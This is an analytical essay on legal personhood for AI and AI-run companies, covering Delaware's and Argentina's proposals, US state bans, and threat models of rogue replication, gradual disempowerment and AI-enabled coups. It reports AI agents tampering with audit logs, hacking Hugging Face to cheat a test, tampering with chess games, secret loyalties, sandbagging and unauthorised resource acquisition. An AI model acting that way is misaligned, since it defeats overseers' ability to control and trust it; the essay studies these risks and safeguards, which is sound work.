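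But another part of the draft says that being the member does not by itself make the member liable for the company's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". If a court gave priority to that rule, the firms would again lose 900,000 dollars. The draft also protects the member from some claims if the company had adequate capital at the time of the act, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of the company's finances before an accident. The firms could reply that 100,000 dollars was never enough for a business able to destroy 1 million dollars' worth of data. The draft does not resolve the conflict, which is a serious gap in a law meant to make clear who pays.

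Under the A-corp scheme, the company would also pay its 100,000 dollars first. The human owner could be responsible for the rest if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, for instance by insisting on backups. If not, the firms would bear the remaining loss.

| Scheme | First $100,000 | Remaining $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina's automated company | The company | The injured firms, unless someone else is liable |
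| Delaware's AIC, if the shield prevails | The company | The injured firms |
| Delaware's AIC, if the duty to add capital prevails | The company | The member, as far as it can pay |
| A-corp | The A-corp | The owner if the harm was reasonably avoidable, otherwise the injured firms |

How much capital the company has also affects how carefully the AI behaves. Suppose the manager can earn an extra 50,000 dollars by skipping backups, with a 10% chance of causing the 1 million dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100,000 dollars, twice the gain. But the company would have only 150,000 dollars to lose, including the extra 50,000, so its own expected loss is 15,000 dollars and skipping backups is still profitable. It would be unprofitable only if the company had started with more than 450,000 dollars.

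A company that expected large future profits would be more careful than this, because it would lose those too if it went bankrupt. Even so, the prospect of losing its resources deters an AI only up to the value of those resources. A poor A-corp, or one about to fail anyway, has little reason to avoid causing large harm to others.

### The liability-shield objection

Critics of the Delaware draft see it mainly as a way for technology companies to avoid liability for what their AIs do. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency* reports that he was concerned the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their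 investors from responsibility for reckless acts. He also feared that hidden interests could use the rules to shut out competitors.

Comer asked for documents going back to January 2025, including conversations with consultants and internal AI chat logs, by 9 November. Meyer's office told reporters it was reviewing the letter. The press does not appear to have reported a formal reply by the end of November. State officials had earlier declined to say whether Delaware was paying Norm Ai or what agreements the two had, which makes Comer's second concern harder to dismiss.

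Patibanda-Sanchez rejects the description of the AIC as a shield. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes her as saying that the aim was to "define where exactly liability lands" when an AI does wrong. Callahan argues that no one is now clearly responsible for an AI agent's mistakes, and that the ordinary people it deals with suffer as a result. But John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be the incentive for companies to take part. He compared it to the protection any limited liability company gives its owners.

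His comparison is the better defence. Anyone can already put an AI to work inside an ordinary limited liability company, whose owners generally have no continuing duty to add capital. An AIC's member would have that duty, and the AIC would also be subject to the log and the state's power to close it. In return, the member would be protected from the argument that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, provided the AIC had adequate capital at the time. Whether this exchange is good for the public depends on how much capital the state demands and whether courts enforce the duty to add more, both of which the draft leaves open.

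Limited liability is less worrying in ordinary companies partly because people run them. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports critics' argument that human managers also have consciences and fear losing their jobs and reputations or going to prison. An AI manager may have none of these restraints. Arbel and colleagues would reply that it still needs resources and so has a reason to avoid fines. But fines are only one restraint among several, and they deter least when the company has little money.

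One weakness of supervision is that the AI manager would write the log that officials later used to judge it. Fasken notes recent reports of AI agents manipulating records and audit logs. In July 2026, a swarm of agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to try to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Asked about cases like this, Callahan told WHYY that people were confusing a sealed computing environment with a supervised legal trial: "The difference is like a firewall and a fire code." The two are different, but officials cannot enforce a code without reliable evidence, so someone other than the AI would have to keep a copy of the records that the AI could not alter.

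The prediction that AI businesses will otherwise go offshore is also weaker than it sounds. According to Fasken, critics say that this law and no control at all are not the only options, since AI can keep working inside companies that humans run. The firms most likely to volunteer for a sandbox are presumably willing to keep logs, set aside capital and warn their customers. Someone who wants to put an AI beyond the reach of any court would gain little by applying. Legislators could therefore learn a good deal from the trial about careful operators but almost nothing about the rest.

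Delaware also has a financial interest in the outcome. Taxes and fees from registered companies bring the state more than 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been competing for those companies. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Argentina hopes to attract the same kind of business. The case for licensing depends on registrars being willing to fine and dissolve AI-run companies, but a government that relies on fees from those companies, or fears losing them to a rival, has a reason to be lenient.

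Fasken raises the possibility of requiring insurance, a guarantee from a parent company, or more capital in riskier lines of business. Insurance would address the worked example most directly. If the company had to carry 1 million dollars of insurance, the firms would recover their losses even if the member had no money. The insurer would also have its own reason to check that the AI was making backups, and could refuse to cover a company whose AI it did not trust.

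## The case against legal personhood for AI

Opponents of AI personhood think no AI should own anything or hold rights in its own name, and many would also refuse to register companies with no human in charge. They can accept that the law could recognise a machine as a person. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the dominant theory among lawyers counts anything with legal rights or duties as a person. The stronger objections are about what would happen once AIs had this status.

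### Milei and Harari in the Financial Times

In the first week of June 2026, Javier Milei and Federico Sturzenegger announced the "non-human corporation" in the Financial Times. *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes Milei's definition, "entities operated by AI agents or robots". Humans could be shareholders but would not have to be, according to Daily Maverick. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the Financial Times on 8 June. He warned that a country that allowed such corporations could become an "AI-state", in which they might govern the inhabitants (*Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari*, Buenos Aires Times, 2026).

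Milei published his rebuttal, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), on 18 June. He wrote that legal personhood gives an organisation its own assets and puts its legal relationships in one place. If AI-run firms are riskier than others, it matters more that their victims can find assets to claim against.

This shows only that a registered company with money is a better defendant than nobody. At present, victims usually already have a defendant, because a person or an ordinary company runs the AI and victims can pursue that operator's assets. A non-human corporation might replace the operator with a poorer defendant.

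Harari bases his warning on the Dutch East India Company, which governed territory in Asia for its shareholders' profit. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company its powers to rule, fight and make treaties, whereas Argentina could dissolve an AI-run company or seize its assets. He is right that registering a company does not give it the Dutch company's powers. For a rich company to become an AI-state, Harari's argument also requires it to gain influence over the government that is supposed to control it. Milei assumes that governments will stay strong enough and willing to act against such companies. His claim that a company will "never" hold the state's monopoly of power is a prediction and does not follow from company law.

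### Why prison matters

Harari's main objection is that the threat of jail would not deter an AI. According to Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, a translation of his column, he argues that human executives weigh their company's success against the fear of decades in jail. He also cites experiments by the research group Palisade Research in which AI models that were losing to a powerful chess program tampered with the game. He expects AI managers to exploit gaps in the law in the same way.

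Milei replied that humans look for loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after the Enron fraud. He also saw a contradiction in Harari's claims that punishment cannot deter an AI, but that bankruptcy would be like death to it and it would do anything to survive. Milei argued that an AI with that much to lose should be more careful to obey the law than a human executive.

However, the two claims are compatible. Suppose an AI-run company has 50,000 dollars left and will close next month unless it commits a fraud that would bring in 1 million dollars. If it commits the fraud, there is a 50% chance that the police find out and a court closes the company, but otherwise it survives. The more the AI fears bankruptcy, the more attractive the fraud becomes. A human manager in the same position could still go to prison, and that penalty does not shrink with the company's bank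 balance. Prison can therefore deter fraud even when fines no longer do. Milei promises that AI-run firms would face the same penalties as other companies, but he offers no substitute for the penalties that managers face personally.

A state could instead threaten to delete the AI, but this would deter it only if the state could find every copy and the AI cared about being deleted. In Hao and Ho's written scenarios, models trained to identify with their weights usually accepted shutdown if an identical copy would take over. Similarly, the threat of losing one company might not deter an AI that ran ten.

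The objection assumes that an AI behaves well only if it fears punishment, but developers can train an AI to refuse to commit fraud whatever the reward, which nobody can do with a human manager. The chess experiments are one reason to doubt that such training is reliable. The objection is also much weaker if the law still requires a human director who can go to prison for what the company does.

### What else personhood would open

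Harari calls legal personhood a master key. In his column, which La Nación's *La respuesta de Milei a Yuval Harari por cuestionar su iniciativa* gives in Spanish, he writes that a non-human corporation could presumably own assets, hire employees, trade abroad, sue and donate to political campaigns. No human would have to take part or be liable. HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* adds that millions of agents could do these things at digital speed. A court that can handle a few hundred lawsuits filed by a company's human lawyers might not cope with a million filed by its software.

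The obvious reply is that a legislature can grant some of these rights and withhold others. Liebman describes a "bundle theory" in which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, and Salib and Goldstein propose granting only some of the rights. For example, a country could let an AI own a warehouse but forbid it from funding a political candidate.

Dividing the rights is harder in practice. Many statutes give a right or permission to any "person", so if legislators add AIs to the general definition of that word, they give AIs all of those rights and permissions, including ones they have not considered. Courts can also extend rights further than legislators intended. In 2010, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on independent political spending by corporations. Harari's objection is therefore strong against a general grant of personhood, or against putting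 AIs into a form of company that already has broad rights. It is weaker against a new status with a short list of powers, although courts might still lengthen the list.

### Humans who hide behind the AI

Another objection is that someone could take the profits out of an AI-run company and blame the machine when it harmed people. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that an AI specialist called Milei's plan "programmed impunity". An ordinary company protects its owners too, but it normally has a human manager whom victims can sue and the state can prosecute.

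The European Parliament faced this objection in 2017 over a proposal meant to help victims. On 16 February, it passed a resolution that recommended considering, in the long run, a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter condemning the resolution on technical, ethical and legal grounds. They called legal personality for a robot "inappropriate whatever the legal status model". Later EU proposals dropped the idea.

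Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant developed the legal argument the same year in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accepted that lawmakers could make an AI a legal person but thought this morally unnecessary and legally troublesome. They reviewed earlier cases in which artificial legal persons had led to abuse or incoherence, and concluded that the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account outweighed any moral interest its status might protect.

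Supporters of AI personhood often point out that the law could also give rights to rivers. *Tool or Colleague?* objects that the purpose is different. When the legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed rights for trees and rivers in 1972, he wanted people to be able to go to court for an environment they valued. Many recent arguments for AI personhood are instead based on how AI behaves or how people treat it. But this objection does not apply to Milei or the European Parliament, who, like Stone, based their arguments on what the status would do for people.

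In *Beyond Personhood* (2025), Baeyaert traces legal persons from Roman law to companies and protected rivers and finds that lawmakers often created them because they were useful for governing, whether or not they had moral agency. He would give AI a limited legal status in areas such as financial services and medical diagnostics, with humans still ultimately accountable. This would prevent people from using the AI's status to escape liability. But if a human answers for everything the AI does, much of the reason for making it a legal person disappears, and a register of AI systems and compulsory insurance might achieve the same result.

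The screen objection and the deterrence objection also apply to different companies. The screen objection applies when a human secretly controls the AI. Prison can deter that human if investigators can identify them, so this problem calls for strict disclosure of who owns and profits from a company. The deterrence objection applies when there is no such human to find, which is a reason to insist on a human manager.

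### Whether a grant could be reversed

Harari had raised the issue at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where he compared AIs to immigrants who might ask to be recognised as persons. He said countries must decide now, before it is too late, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

Legal personhood for AI would probably be hard to withdraw once granted. AI-run companies would have money for lawyers and lobbyists, and their human shareholders, lenders and employees would also lose if the companies closed. American experience with ordinary corporations suggests the same. Liebman notes that campaigners have obtained state and local resolutions calling for a constitutional amendment to end corporate personhood, yet corporations remain legal persons. Abolishing a whole class of companies is much harder than dissolving a single one, which courts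 can do quite easily.

Salib and Goldstein expect humans to unite and cancel AI rights if AIs do something terrible. That is plausible after a sudden disaster, but less so if AIs gain influence slowly while many people profit from them. A time limit like the one in Delaware's draft would help, because the experiment would end unless legislators voted to continue it.

A ban on AI personhood is easier to undo than a grant of it, since repealing a ban takes nothing away from anyone. This favours waiting, unless Salib and Goldstein are right that humans must grant rights early to be believed. If they are, repealing the ban later could be too late.

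### American states that have barred AI personhood

Several American states have acted on this view or are considering it.

| State | Status | Wording or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted March 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | Defines "person" for the state's code, after legislators removed an explicit ban |
| Utah | Enacted 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
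| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any machine |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026 | Would bar AI personhood |
| Ohio | Pending in June 2026 | Would bar AI personhood and declare that no AI is conscious |
| Missouri | Pending in June 2026 | Would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" |
| South Carolina and Washington | Pending in June 2026 | Would bar legal personhood for 11 categories of nonhuman things |

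The Utah wording and the history of North Dakota's law come from Liebman. Tennessee's official caption comes from FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. Oklahoma's bill passed the House 94 to 2, and a committee had recommended it by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

Some early bills to deny AI personhood had other main targets. Idaho's sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, a tree that owned itself, and a brothel staffed by robots. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and it also covers the weather and astronomical objects. Later sponsors have been more concerned with AI itself. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites AI chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid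 growing fight* reports that Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, thinks AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would" and wants to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto it.

In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost criticises these laws because none of them expires or provides for scientific review. He agrees that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some inner experience within a decade. He proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. His criticism is strongest against the bills in Ohio and Missouri, which state as fact that AI has no inner life. The arguments about prison, political spending and hidden owners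 do not depend on that claim, and a legislature could ban AI personhood without making it. The Nonhuman Rights Project has also challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

### What a ban leaves untouched

None of these laws affects who controls a cryptocurrency wallet in practice. An Automaton in Idaho can still spend its 500 dollars, and the state's courts would presumably have refused to treat it as the owner even before 2022. To hold land, shares or a bank account, it would still need a human or a company to act for it.

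Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) preserves the legal status of corporations and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. If an ordinary company lets an AI make its decisions, the legal person is the company, so a ban on personhood for the AI does not obviously apply. Liebman cites Linda Halsey, who argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the legal status of corporations operated through AI.

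Ohio's bill would go further by denying AI legal rights as a manager, property owner or spouse, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. That could close the route through ordinary companies, at least on paper, but an owner could appoint a human manager who signs whatever the AI decides. The AI's role would then be harder to see, but there would be someone to prosecute, which would address the deterrence objection.

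Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist at Daily Maverick, fears unregistered agents more. He calls one that drains someone's account a "ghost", because there is nobody to summon or fine, and describes personhood as a "leash". But, as with Delaware's sandbox, the people most likely to misuse an agent have the least reason to register it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, disagrees with Sidley and says agents should have "no more rights or freedoms than a laptop computer". A ban on AI personhood would mostly turn away operators who are willing to identify themselves, and they can already use an ordinary company.

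Neither granting AI legal personhood nor banning it does much about an agent that has no responsible human behind it. Such an agent still needs computing power, and an exchange if it wants to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Cloud companies and exchanges have owners, offices and licences they could lose, so a state could require them to identify a responsible human for each account and close accounts that have none. The state laws on personhood do not by themselves impose that duty, and an agent could still look for a host in a country that doesn't impose it.

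## The view that AIs could gain power without legal rights

The fourth view is that AIs could become powerful whatever their legal status. A misaligned AI could unlawfully take money and computing power and keep control of them without legally owning them. Or people could legally and voluntarily hand over work and decisions to AIs until people could no longer reclaim control.

### Why more resources help with almost any goal

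The argument that AIs could accumulate resources unlawfully begins with why an AI would want money or computers. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and their goals and to acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

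An AI whose only goal is to prove theorems would still benefit from money, which buys computers to prove more theorems and protection from being switched off. The same reasoning applies to other goals, such as making paper clips. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued that an AI could turn matter and energy into extra hardware, backups and defences, which help with almost any goal. Omohundro's later version, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that an AI has a reason to copy itself and spread the copies out, so that it loses less if one is destroyed.

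In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and set out to express them mathematically. Even if the arguments are sound, they show only that resources would be useful to an AI, not that it would steal them. For a small task such as booking one flight, an AI would gain almost nothing from a second server.

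Theft is also risky. Suppose the theorem prover can lawfully prove 100 theorems, or 200 if it steals computing power, but will prove none if it is caught. Stealing is worthwhile if the chance of being caught is below 50%. If the stolen computers would raise its output only to 105, stealing is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 5%. Omohundro allows for this risk in his later version, where he suggests that criminal systems might agree to adopt law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. The argument therefore gives most reason to worry about AIs with open-ended goals that have a lot to gain from stealing and expect to get away with it.

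### Rogue replication

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI agents, described a threat it called rogue replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as a self-sustaining population of agents that continues after its original task ends and runs without any principal's authorisation. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, the agents would need to earn money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies of themselves, and adapt to obstacles such as new security measures.

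The first three abilities form a cycle, because earnings pay for computers, which run more instances that can earn. Suppose each instance costs 100 dollars a month to run and earns 120. If the agents spend the surplus on new instances and can always find more work, their number doubles in about four months. If each earns only 90 dollars, the population shrinks. Adapting is probably the hardest part, since people would keep trying to stop the agents. An agent might copy itself once in a test and still fail to survive for months in those conditions.

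AI agents would not need legal personhood to gain power. But they would still depend on other people's computers, so requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would hinder them much more than banning AI personhood would.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* also points out that the copies best at earning money and resisting interference would gradually replace the others. If so, a population could come to seek resources even if the first agent had no such aim. But this selection requires differences between copies, and instances of the same weights start out alike, so it would be slow unless the agents changed their instructions or retrained themselves.

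*The Closing Window* (2026) accepts that some agents of this kind could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. Agents capable of catastrophe, though, could be extremely difficult to shut down. The paper cites a report by the research organisation RAND that considered disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high in the atmosphere, or trying to shut down the internet worldwide. Either would do so much damage that a government might well hesitate until it was too late.

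More recently, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. However, starting such a group on a company's own computers is much easier than paying for servers elsewhere and continuing to run there.

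Some forecasts went much further. In the Rogue Replication Timeline, a variant of the scenario *AI 2027*, the first rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November, with 70% of them trying to earn income. The best-known incidents of 2026 were very different. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in OpenAI's own test.

If the theory of unlawful accumulation is right, the first signs should be small. Companies would find AI instances still running that they thought they had shut down. Cloud providers would find paid-up accounts with no person or company behind them. The most important sign would be such agents using their own earnings to multiply even after their hosts had begun removing them. A single escaped copy that soon ran out of money would be evidence of poor security, but not of a population able to accumulate power.

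### How people could hand over power

Under the theory of gradual transfer, AIs could gain power without wanting it or stealing anything. In a 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people, and that this incentive will weaken as AI takes over what people now provide.

In the simplest version of the argument, the economy changes first. Companies replace workers with AIs that cost less, and later replace managers with AIs that decide faster. People who lose their wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. The displaced workers also can no longer gain anything by threatening to strike or resign.

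Culture has also depended on people. A group whose beliefs kept its members from working or raising children would tend to die out, along with those beliefs. When AIs do the work, harmful beliefs can survive much longer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that mostly criticises the theory, calls this a great point. AIs would also produce more of what people read and watch, which could change their values.

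States need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and accept the government's authority. Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, including 80 billion from taxes on workers. If half the workforce goes on strike for a month, the government loses about 3.3 billion dollars. If automation has cut the taxes from workers to 10 billion, the same strike costs it about 0.4 billion, and most of the economy keeps running.

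*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares this future with states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have spent oil money on schools, health care and public jobs while giving citizens little say in government. They are better examples of people living comfortably without much influence. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shows that oil wealth doesn't inevitably leave citizens with little influence.

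A ruler who wants protesters shot needs soldiers to do it, and soldiers can refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators with AI systems, which are faster and perhaps cheaper. The paper raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for human disobedience. If they could not, a government would need much less public consent.

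### How the changes reinforce one another

A delivery company might replace its dispatchers with AIs and grow rich. It could then give money to politicians who favour automation, while AI-written articles describe human checks as old-fashioned. The government, now reliant on the company's taxes, might drop a rule requiring a person to approve certain decisions. Rival companies would then have to remove their own human staff or lose business.

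Everyone in this story acts for ordinary reasons, and the AIs do the work that people give them. The company has more money to influence politics, the new law makes automation more profitable, and the change in public opinion makes both easier to defend. One company would find it hard to stop because its competitors would carry on.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a similar process between one person and an AI that can only give advice. The AI gains influence as the user stops checking its answers, and those answers affect how quickly the user stops checking. For example, a minister who used to read every draft law might eventually sign whatever the AI had written. A test before release may show that no single answer can do much harm, but the potential harm grows as the user comes to trust the system.

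*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A government that relies on AI to write laws but could return to human drafters next year doesn't meet this definition.

### Whether owners would keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose their wages and still own the economy. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from cheap copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs. If wages stay above that cost, governments can tax them at more than 50%. AIs could also invest people's money, so owners wouldn't need to understand the new economy.

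This objection makes legal personhood more important than the fourth view suggests. An AI cannot legally keep its earnings without the right to own property, so denying it that right closes one route by which wealth could pass from humans to AIs. The main remaining route is for AIs to manage wealth in their owners' names but increasingly use it for purposes other than their owners'.

In the comments under the notes, supporters of the theory replied that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. The critic answered that this is already true. A supporter pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a living from work, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

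Supporters also doubt that ownership on paper would continue to bring control. They cite His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was overthrown. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but the kings lost that power to people who wanted it and were prepared to fight. That resembles a seizure of power by AIs more than a gradual transfer that nobody intended.

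The critic concludes that most people might lose power while a small group of owners and officials kept it. The notes put the chance that developers learn to align AIs but every human loses power anyway at about a tenth of the chance of either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. These numbers are guesses, but the underlying point is strong, because the loss of wages and the weaker need for soldiers explain well why ordinary citizens would lose influence but not why the owner of the robots would.

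### Whether voters and governments would respond

In response to fears of gradual disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues argue that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Governments could tax AI-run companies and share the proceeds. *Position* favours introducing such taxes early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens who no longer fund them.

But payments from the state might not restore people's influence. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told 80,000 Hours that people who lived on such payments would become something like full-time activists, campaigning for a larger share for their group. They would also have to compete with other uses of the same resources, such as running millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Duvenaud's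 personal estimate of the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 is 70% to 80%. That estimate covers more than gradual disempowerment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out resistance. It includes feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička thinks people would notice what was happening, organise and fight back. They might even act before AI was very powerful, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause a run on it. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict rather than a quiet decline.

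The American state laws against AI personhood are some evidence for his view, since legislators passed them before any state had recognised an AI as a legal person. But those laws still allow ordinary companies to let AIs make their decisions, so they are weak evidence that people will resist where AIs are actually gaining power. Strikes and mutinies also work only while the economy still needs human workers and the army still needs human soldiers.

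### Whether well-aligned AIs would prevent it

If AIs reliably did what people wanted, leaders could ask them where current policies would lead. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that truthful AIs would warn the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies that they were about to lose control. This group is small enough to reach an agreement, and its members would deal with one another repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep the agreement. In a LessWrong discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argued that corrigible AIs, which let people correct them or shut them down, would solve this kind of problem.

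Supporters reply that it matters whom the AIs would be aligned with. An AI that works for a ministry might serve the ministry as an institution, and the minister would then merely approve decisions the AI had made. If government AIs instead obeyed the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI takes over.

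The critic also tried to build the best case for the theory and found it more convincing than expected. In this case, companies sell AIs that flatter customers because customers prefer them, and truthful AIs lose market share. Two countries fail to agree because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems closely enough to check whether that country will keep its word. Even so, the critic thought companies would want truthful AIs for their own use, and that alignment would therefore make a gradual loss of control much less likely, provided that powerful people used AIs that told them unwelcome things and acted on the advice.

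### Early signs of a gradual transfer

If the theory is right, workers' share of both national income and tax revenue should fall, and governments should then become less responsive to workers' demands. Armed forces should need fewer people whose refusal could stop an operation. Managers and officials should overrule AI advice less often, including when it is wrong.

Most of these changes would also occur if power were passing to a few rich people. To tell whether it is passing to AIs instead, one could look at what happens when a company's owners disagree with the AI that manages it. Shareholders still have control if they can replace the AI and the company then does what they want, but they have already lost much of it if they vote to replace the AI and the company can't operate without it.

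## The view that humans will remain the actors behind AI

People who hold the fifth view think that those who talk of AI actors are blaming the wrong party. They see a person, company or government behind every capable AI, running it and gaining from what it does. If an AI commanded an army, they would ask whose army it was. Some hold this view because they expect AI to become so capable and obedient that one person could take over a country with it, others because they expect it to spread slowly through institutions that keep it under control.

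### A human ruler with an AI army

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger of one-person rule in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument, like the theory of gradual transfer, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on people who can refuse to obey.

Suppose a president needs 20 officers to help him close parliament illegally, and each is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. If one AI system runs all 20 units, the president needs only that system to obey. Real officers watch one another, though, and plotters often win by making success look inevitable, so human officers are a weaker check than the 12% suggests. They still matter as a check, and Davidson and colleagues think coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other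 soldiers to be too.

They identify three ways advanced AI could remove this check. One is an AI workforce that openly answers to a single leader. The leader need not be planning a coup when he asks for it. For example, a head of state might insist during a military crisis that robot soldiers obey him, since he is already commander-in-chief. The developers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, and some robots might later follow an illegal order.

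An AI could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it seems to serve its employer but works for someone else. Building one in 2025 would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might notice or talk. If AIs did a company's research, its chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and that model could pass it on to its successors. An army might eventually buy one of these models, test it carefully and find nothing, because its auditors had weaker AI than the company. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception possible in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

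The remaining danger is that a few people could have sole access to the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, and AIs could replace most of their staff. A president with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of military robots that were not already loyal to him. He would not need all of them, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

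These dangers can also reinforce one another. An AI that openly obeys a chief executive can insert the secret loyalty, and a secretly loyal AI can deliberately do badly on tests so that nobody else learns what it can do. In all these cases a human takes power, whether or not the AI is a legal person.

### Safeguards against a one-person coup

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They would also divide control of military AI so that nobody could command enough of it to stage a coup. An army might give each of five officers control of a fifth of its autonomous weapons. But if the same developer's AI had designed all the weapons, a secret loyalty could put all five parts under the same control, so the army should use AI from several developers. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never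 fire on a country's own citizens. A government would then still need human soldiers to put down an uprising, and they could refuse.

Proponents of this view want auditors at AI companies to see the training data and code as well as the finished model. A developer could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty introduced during training. Proponents also want legislators from all major parties to know what the most powerful systems can do, and several independent groups to have access to those systems.

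Deciding what a law-abiding AI should do is much harder when people disagree about the law. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament might each claim to be acting legally. Having the AI follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives those writers enormous power, and if it defers to a committee instead, the committee could stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues have no firm solution and recommend testing the AI on as many strange cases as possible.

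A ruler could also try to remove the safeguards. Proponents of the safeguards reply that a government cannot unilaterally rewrite its contract with an AI company, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. These are good reasons to adopt the safeguards early, but a determined president with emergency powers might ignore the contract.

### Whether the ruler would stay in charge

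Someone who seizes a country with AI might not keep it. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power for themselves, because the leader would have to trust the AIs to carry it out and could not easily use humans to control them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a leader might use AIs that were only pretending to share his goals, and that the coup might succeed until the AIs turned on him.

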